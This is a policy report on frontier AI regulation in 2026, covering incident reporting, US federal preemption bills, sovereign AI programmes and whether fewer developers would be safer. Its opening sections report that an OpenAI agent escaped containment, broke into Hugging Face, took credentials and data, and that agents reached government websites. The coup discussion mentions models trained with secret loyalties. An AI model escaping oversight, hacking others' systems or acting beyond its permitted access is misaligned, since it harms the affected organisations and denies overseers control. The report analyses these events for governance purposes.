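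Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack by an American developer's models. It first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading hosted models from American developers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

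*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that the FBI became involved. State reporting laws were harder to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, is hard to establish in this case. New York's law was also not yet in force.

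OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Yicai. The office could ask questions in July, but it could not compel answers or impose fines until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

Other governments mostly depended on what OpenAI chose to publish. Thailand's cyber security agency, for example, relayed the company's account in ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share confidential information with governments outside the bloc only if it already has confidentiality agreements with them.

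### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside this duty. The duty applies to developers whose models are on the market, and the act exempts testing before release. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

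The best argument that OpenAI had to report the incident is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. Sol was already available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI found that agents running on Sol had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI's duty to report would have been much more doubtful, although the harm would have been nearly the same.

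The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor description of an accidental escape, even one that leads to a break-in at a real company.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be under the act. The act lists harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, whereas Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and credentials. The EU's code of practice is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but somebody must still decide when the five days begin. If they began when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the company had five days from 20 July. A regulator could also ask whether the team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May should have prompted an earlier investigation.

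### Incidents that fall between authorities

Several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant German-language wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts differ on whether OpenAI filed an EU report |
| RubyGems, an online software registry, May | Outside researchers | OpenAI filed no formal EU report |
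| Australian Medicare portal, June | Australia's prime minister | OpenAI had learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September |
| Websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, mid-2026 | Transluce, an independent laboratory | OpenAI confirmed it in September |

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesman who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. OpenAI said its agents had used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

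According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the notice to Australia went to a public mailbox. OpenAI had not noticed its agents' access to the two American government websites. One of these belonged to the Commerce Department, which had made Anthropic withdraw two models in a single afternoon that June. That power over one developer did not help the department detect what another developer's agents were doing on its own website.

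A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, asking a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

These cases support the argument that differing rules can leave some authorities uninformed about an incident. OpenAI arguably did not have to report to the states an attack that it did report to the EU, and no agreement required either side to pass information on. But fragmentation explains only part of the problem. Regulators did not discover any of these incidents, and a common duty to report would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of what its agents had done. Common rules would also have needed to cover internal monitoring, including of models the company did not plan to release.

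### Whether developers escape to weaker rules

*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging a business so that weaker rules apply to it. A developer could move its headquarters, launch its models elsewhere first or leave a strict market.

A developer gains little by moving its headquarters, because European, South Korean and Chinese rules mostly depend on where the customers are. There is no clear case of a frontier developer moving abroad to escape safety rules. The nearest example is Manus, which builds agents on other companies' models and moved from China to Singapore in 2025. It moved under pressure from American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, and safety law had little to do with it. The move also did not free Manus from Chinese oversight, as China's commerce ministry opened a review when Meta agreed to buy the company that December.

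Leaving a strict market usually costs far more than complying with its rules. A developer that earns $1 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, would lose $200 million in annual revenue by leaving. The Future Society's highest estimate of the cost of compliance was €1.41 million per model. Paperwork alone would rarely justify leaving, but a rule that banned a popular feature or exposed trade secrets might.

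Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU, or withheld them:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU users | Uncertainty about EU regulation |

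The delays lasted about four to eighteen months. They show that companies will treat Europe separately when its rules affect a product, but they provide little evidence about how companies respond to safety rules, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. It is also hard to know how much of each delay the law caused, since companies often launch in one language or country before others.

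Withholding an open-weight model from one region is mostly symbolic, because the files are easy to copy. Europe lost some of the commercial benefit of Llama 3.2 without gaining much protection from misuse.

Developers can avoid many rules more easily by not releasing a model than by relocating. OpenAI stayed in California and ran its unreleased prototype outside the main reach of the AI Act. This gap would remain even if every country adopted the EU's law unchanged, and it could become more important as laboratories use their best models internally for AI research.

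The other argument against fragmentation is that complying with each country's rules separately favours large firms. This depends on fixed costs, which burden followers more than the leading developers.

### Whether strict rules spread

Supporters of national rules hope that strict rules in one market will set practice elsewhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, with a capable regulator and strict rules. The rules must also target something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make different versions for different markets.

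Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU has about 450 million people and strict rules that apply to any developer serving them, but its regulator is small. Developers can also easily provide different features and reports in Europe, though they can't easily train separate safeguards into a model for it.

Some evidence suggests that EU rules influence how AI developers behave elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and xAI signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The code was partly based on what leading developers already did, so similar behaviour outside the EU doesn't prove that EU rules caused it.

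It is equally unclear what prompted OpenAI's response to the 2026 incidents. In September it announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, shortly after the Commission had warned developers to take incident reports seriously, according to Euractiv. Journalists, researchers and its own employees were also criticising the company at the time, so the warning may have made little difference.

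Other governments have copied the EU selectively. Like the EU, South Korea combines extra duties for risky uses of AI with a compute threshold, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and its fines are very small. Japan and Britain chose not to pass a similar law. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules probably makes them a less attractive model.

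### Learning from different rules

Governments can learn from each other's trials only if their rules differ and they can see each other's results. Three American states adopted the same definition of a critical incident, with the same gap, so their rules don't differ on this point. The EU's broader duty did produce a report on the Hugging Face break-in. That comparison is useful, but it rests on one incident, which OpenAI might have reported voluntarily.

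The case also shows the danger of one bad global rule. If the states' definition had been the international standard, OpenAI would arguably not have had to report to anyone. With several rules, a mistake in one is less likely to leave every government uninformed. This benefit is small if the government that receives a report does not share it. Developers' reports often contain trade secrets or security details, so each would need a version that other regulators could read.

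National rules also give countries some influence over systems built abroad, but how much depends on the size of their market. The AI Office can threaten a developer with a large fine and the loss of European customers. Australia can investigate an intrusion into a government portal, but it has only about 27 million people, so a threat to exclude a developer would matter less to that developer. Its government also had to rely on OpenAI for the first notice. Many smaller countries may be able to get answers quickly only by acting with others.

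### Sovereign AI and what it imports

Some governments want a say over foreign models and also run *sovereign AI* programmes, which try to build or run models under the country's own control so that no foreign company or government can cut off access. In practice, these programmes control some layers of the supply chain and import others.

| Programme | What it controls | What it imports |
|---|---|---|
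| Switzerland's Apertus | Weights, training data and code, and a public supercomputer | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea's national model competition | Funding and the choice of developers | Nvidia chips |
| France's Mistral, a private company with government backing | Weights and a data centre near Paris | Nvidia chips and part of its investment |
| Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi | Land, electricity and buildings | Nvidia chips, under American export licences, and OpenAI's involvement |

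Apertus, released in September 2025, is one of the most independent of these models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published its weights, training code and data recipes. It has up to 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

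Apertus used slightly more training compute than Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, yet it was never close to the frontier. It evidently lacked more than compute. Moonshot had newer methods, a different model design and much more work on the final stages of training, and a government can't obtain these just by buying chips.

South Korea has tried to keep foreign components out of the model itself. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from its competition because a component of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. This rule should help South Korean engineers learn to build models from scratch, but it adds little day-to-day control, because Alibaba could not have switched off weights that Naver already had. The US government can still refuse to license the chips for Naver's competitors.

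If the United States banned chip exports to a country with a sovereign model, the country could keep running the weights on the machines it already had, which is an advantage over renting access to a closed model. It would fall behind when it needed to train a successor. If the cost of frontier training runs keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a country that matches frontier spending today and keeps its training budget flat will be spending about a fourteenth of the frontier amount after three years.

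## The United States: state laws, federal law and voluntary commitments

A country that builds its AI on American chips and models depends partly on American law, and the United States has not decided between a single federal rule and separate state laws. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and the White House relies mainly on promises from the companies. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

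### Ceilings and floors

Under the doctrine of *preemption*, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. Federal law sets a ceiling if states may not demand more, and a floor if it overrides only weaker state rules.

Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours, and California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. If the federal deadline were a ceiling, it would replace both state deadlines, and developers would have seven days everywhere. If it were a floor, New York would keep its 72-hour deadline because it is stricter, but seven days would replace California's 15 days.

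A ceiling therefore moves the power to set conditions on developers to Washington, while a floor leaves it with whichever government is strictest.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without federal rules to replace them. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

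President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court, and a state can keep its law and give up the money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

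The first serious attempt at one came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the example of a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws.

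OpenAI proposed something similar that week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

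Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
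| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a government-licensed verifier assess their models' risks |

Revenue of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million a year that makes a developer "large" in California and New York. The bill would therefore cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which has lighter obligations under the state laws.

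The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The licensed verifier has the harder task of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model could pass. A model with larger expected benefits could therefore carry more risk, even if the people in danger gained little from it. Verifiers could lose their licences for poor work, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct.

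### Emergency orders and section 9(b)

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The developer could demand a department hearing at which the government had to justify the order, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a first order before a final one replaced it.

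This would still give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026, because every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill also bars all federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An administration could probably get around that by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

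Under the ceiling in Section 9(b), states could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. California's rule on training-data summaries would probably survive this time because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

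State attorneys general could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day, even though states could no longer write such rules themselves. A state's case would have to pause if the federal government brought its own.

The July text leaves two gaps that states could not fill. Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties begin only above 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, on the speculative estimate given earlier. If a developer stayed below the threshold, neither the federal government nor any state could require it to report incidents under this kind of law. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap would widen as developers learned to build capable models with less compute.

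The other gap is in timing. Safety frameworks would not be due until a year after the bill became law, but section 9(b) has no delayed start. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its own framework rule months before a federal one replaced it.

The bill does define an incident better than the state laws, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably fell outside the state definitions, but it would probably have qualified under the bill if the model responsible was above the threshold. This is a good reason for a federal law, but one that only set a floor for state laws would achieve the same thing.

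### The November bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that turns section 9(b) into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. That would largely close both gaps. The revision also allows corrective orders, which direct a developer to fix a problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

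Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, likes that it leaves her state free to set its own safeguards. A full discussion draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both followed in early December.

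| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order | Fall in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Order against a dangerous model | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refuse approval before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Block the release | Survive |

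The MONITOR Act is an entry licence, which infrastructure-style rules often use. The SAFE AI Act regulates more of how companies build models. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

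Other proposals include a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a draft that Anthropic has been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspects it mainly serves the company's business interests.

The election gives Democrats control of which bills reach a vote from January 2027. They will also be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any bill still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September, so a ceiling could return as a condition of his signature.

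### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its four-point plan, which covers:

- controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment
- enough authority for oversight staff to stop models from hacking other systems
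- assessments by third parties
- an independent committee of each company's board to review progress reports on the controls

A White House body called the SI Force has given the companies until 31 December to find their own outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The White House announced no penalties for breaking the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "this is a start".

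In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the commitment's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Formally, this leaves all four powers over a model with its developer. Each company chooses its auditor and can release a model that the auditor considers dangerous. The board committee may be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the company.

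The government has kept a good deal of control in practice. The Commerce Department can still use export rules as it did in June, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Developers regulate themselves until officials decide otherwise, and no statute defines when officials may step in or how a company can appeal. Self-regulation therefore divides control between a few companies and the White House, while Congress, the courts and the public have little influence.

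State law could make some of the promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote its White House promises into its framework could face a penalty for breaking them. The July version of section 9(b) would have removed that possibility.

### The industry's case for one rulebook

Supporters of a single rule argue that developers shouldn't have to satisfy fifty legislatures. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes co-sponsor Scott Peters praising the July bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) makes the same case to state governments. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill because the bill might fragment regulation,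 but he signed it.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue, because Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

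A revenue gain of $561 billion would require a large increase in output, about $3.1 trillion if the federal government collects about 18 cents in tax from each extra dollar. If state laws slowed adoption only a tenth as much as Wagener assumes, the revenue gain would shrink to roughly $56 billion.

The estimate also covers far more than frontier safety. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most state laws concern narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions. Section 9(b) would leave many of those narrower laws in place, so the $600 billion figure is little help in deciding whether federal law should be a ceiling or a floor.

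For frontier developers, the patchwork currently consists of three similar laws. The highest of the chatbot-based estimates mentioned earlier put first-year compliance with New York's law at about $283,000. If all fifty states passed equally expensive laws and a developer could reuse none of its compliance work, it would pay about $14 million in the first year. That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so uniform rules would mostly help smaller developers. The state laws already exempt many of them from the heavier duties.

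The industry has a better argument when state rules conflict. A developer can satisfy two different deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but it can't obey both a state that requires it to publish a test result and a state that forbids publication. A floor alone does not solve this problem. State rules also face a democratic objection, since a strict law in California can shape models used in Ohio, where nobody voted for the legislators who wrote it.

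### States that act before Congress

By December 2026 three states had frontier safety laws and Congress had passed none, so supporters of state laws can argue that a federal ceiling in 2025 would have left developers with only their own promises. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and a federal floor, and warning against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

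State laws have also given Congress a model. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as California's and New York's laws, and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California applies its law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

A ceiling would also be harder to correct than a floor if Congress got it wrong. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. With a floor, a state could respond to a new danger while Congress argued about an amendment, instead of having to wait for it.

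Congress could keep that flexibility and remove most of the duplication by setting minimum requirements, defining compute and incidents once, and letting a single federal filing satisfy every state that asks for the same information. SB 53 already allows something like this for incident reports. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline, and a developer would comply by sending one report to the federal government by that deadline.

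## Whether fewer developers would be safer or more dangerous

Some people who worry about AI would rather have few frontier developers, partly because a regulator can read four safety reports closely but not forty. Others consider concentration one of the main dangers. Choosing a regulatory design partly means taking a side, since a strict licence tends to limit the number of developers and access rules help newcomers.

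The case for few developers has four main premises:

1. They race each other less, which leaves more time for safety.
2. They guard their models better against theft.
3. They can agree to slow down.
4. Governments can supervise them more easily.

The case against has three:

1. A company or state that controls a dominant developer could abuse its power.
2. One developer's failure affects everybody who depends on it.
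3. Fewer outsiders have the skill and the motive to check its work.

"Few" can mean one developer or four, and several of these arguments work much better for one of those numbers than for the other.

### Racing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Cutting safety saves time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

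Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore stays ahead by choosing

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

More teams usually means a smaller lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). When losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), this gives the following results:

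| Teams | Average lead | Average probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rival | 0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 86% |

The probabilities are far too high to be forecasts, because the model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the winner takes everything, but the pattern is still informative. Going from six teams to two helps much less than going from two to one. If the United States merged five developers into one and a Chinese developer stayed in the race, there would still be two teams. Making defeat less painful, which lowers *e*, also helps. With a lead of 0.25, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5.

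*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines such a merger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project by the need to beat China, they would find it hard to slow down when caution mattered most.

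Competition can improve safety too. Rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then became more interested in the same practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this account, but also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real".

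Fewer developers would probably race less, but most of the benefit comes from having no close rival. A law setting minimum safety standards for four companies could achieve some of that benefit without merging them.

### Theft

Suppose each of four developers has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. Merging the four into a single developer could therefore be safer even if that developer's chance of theft were three times as high, at 30 percent.

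Forethought expects a single AI project to have more money for security and more help from the government, but also to provoke more serious attacks, possibly before its defences are ready. It thinks centralisation would do more to stop ordinary criminals than to stop China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single project. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

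Better security for released models helps only until others catch up. If open-weight models match a closed model four months after its release, thieves who steal it on release day get its capabilities four months early. Security matters more for unreleased models, particularly those that a laboratory uses to build their successors.

### Abuse of power

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competition gives developers a strong reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply. A project without rivals could keep its best model for itself, or for the government it works with. It would probably also work more closely with that government, because a president has time to deal closely with only a few organisations.

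Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop the most extreme version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought. Seizing power has always required cooperation from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their jobs could remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
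- Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies or ministries later use.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

Competition among several developers gives decent protection against exclusive access, since other people can buy a similar model. Competitors also employ engineers who might discover a secret loyalty in a rival's system. Competition helps less against a president who already commands the army and wants obedient AI to run it, because that president needs only one willing developer and has more chances of finding one among four companies than with only one.

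A carefully designed project might avoid some of these dangers. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought replies that a government can reverse such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive. It also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own charter. Private companies aren't fully reassuring either, because their customers can't vote out a chief executive. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but a company that won the competition would still hold concentrated power.

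### Shared failures and outside scrutiny

The effect of one developer's failure depends on whom it harms. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If one developer serves everyone, the chance that all users are affected is 5 percent. If four developers each serve a quarter of users and fail independently, that chance falls to 0.05⁴, or less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one developer fails rises to 19 percent.

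Having four developers is therefore much better when a failure hurts only the developer's customers, as an outage does. It is worse when a single failure could hurt everyone, for instance if a model helped somebody start a pandemic. People who worry most about such disasters often prefer fewer developers, while people who worry about dependence prefer more.

Assuming that developers are independent of one another makes the larger number look better in the first case. In practice, rival developers use similar training methods and sometimes the same cloud company, and distillation can copy one model's faults into another. One flaw could therefore affect several developers at once.

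Rivals can also check each other's work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in 2025. They tested only models that were already public, which limited what the tests could prevent. The incidents of 2026 give little support to the idea that rivals are good at catching each other's safety problems. Hugging Face, outside researchers and a government revealed OpenAI's incidents, and none of these was a competing frontier developer.

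Independent evaluators could fill some of the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give an outside team the same kind of continuing access that employees have, and Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. A single project could admit evaluators too, but they would have no other developer to compare it with, and nobody else to evaluate if they fell out with it.

### One project shared by several countries

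A multinational project could have the safety advantages of a single developer without giving one country all the power. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Members would ban advanced AI development everywhere in the world outside their consortium, guard the project closely and share its benefits among themselves. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

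The proposed consortium would remove the race entirely, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests is far better than reducing it. But the consortium needs a ban that China and the United States both obey, and the proposal leaves open how to obtain one. If either country stayed outside, the members' slowdown would benefit a competitor.

Forethought has also discussed a less demanding arrangement, modeled on Intelsat, that treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Intelsat began in 1964 as a group of countries that jointly owned communications satellites. The United States started with about 61 percent of the votes. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. Under a new agreement in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

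Intelsat is a useful precedent because the United States accepted limits on its control despite a large technical lead. It did so with good reason, since an international telephone network is useless without other countries. A country with the best AI may need partners less, although it still needs Dutch and Japanese equipment to make chips. Sharing votes also protects only coalition members. If the first AGI developer became a de facto world government, a possibility Forethought raises, countries outside the coalition would have no vote in it.

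### Whether a few firms can agree to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty: the laboratories might all prefer to slow down together, but each gains by racing while the others wait.

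The number of companies matters because it affects how quickly cheating on an agreement is discovered. In an invented example, two laboratories agree to slow down for 24 months, and each earns 3 units a month while the agreement lasts. A laboratory that secretly races earns 4 a month until its rival notices, after which both race and each earns 1 a month. Keeping the agreement earns a laboratory 72 in total. Cheating undetected for *d* months earns it 4*d* + (24 − *d*), or 24 + 3*d*, which exceeds 72 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than 16 months. Cheating is easier to discover quickly among four companies than among forty, especially with outside evaluators on site.

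But this depends on the cheater losing its advantage once the others start racing again. If six months of secret work produced a permanent lead worth 10 a month, cheating would be worth 4 × 6 + 10 × 18 = 204. AI that speeds up AI research makes such a lead more plausible.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that developers first admit evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later that month, both companies made similar promises to the White House.

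Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. The best open models, most of which are Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Even if unreleased models double that lead to about eight months, a pause among companies in democracies would use it up in less than a year. The rest of the plan may therefore not last without the agreement with China, which Amodei considers the hardest step.

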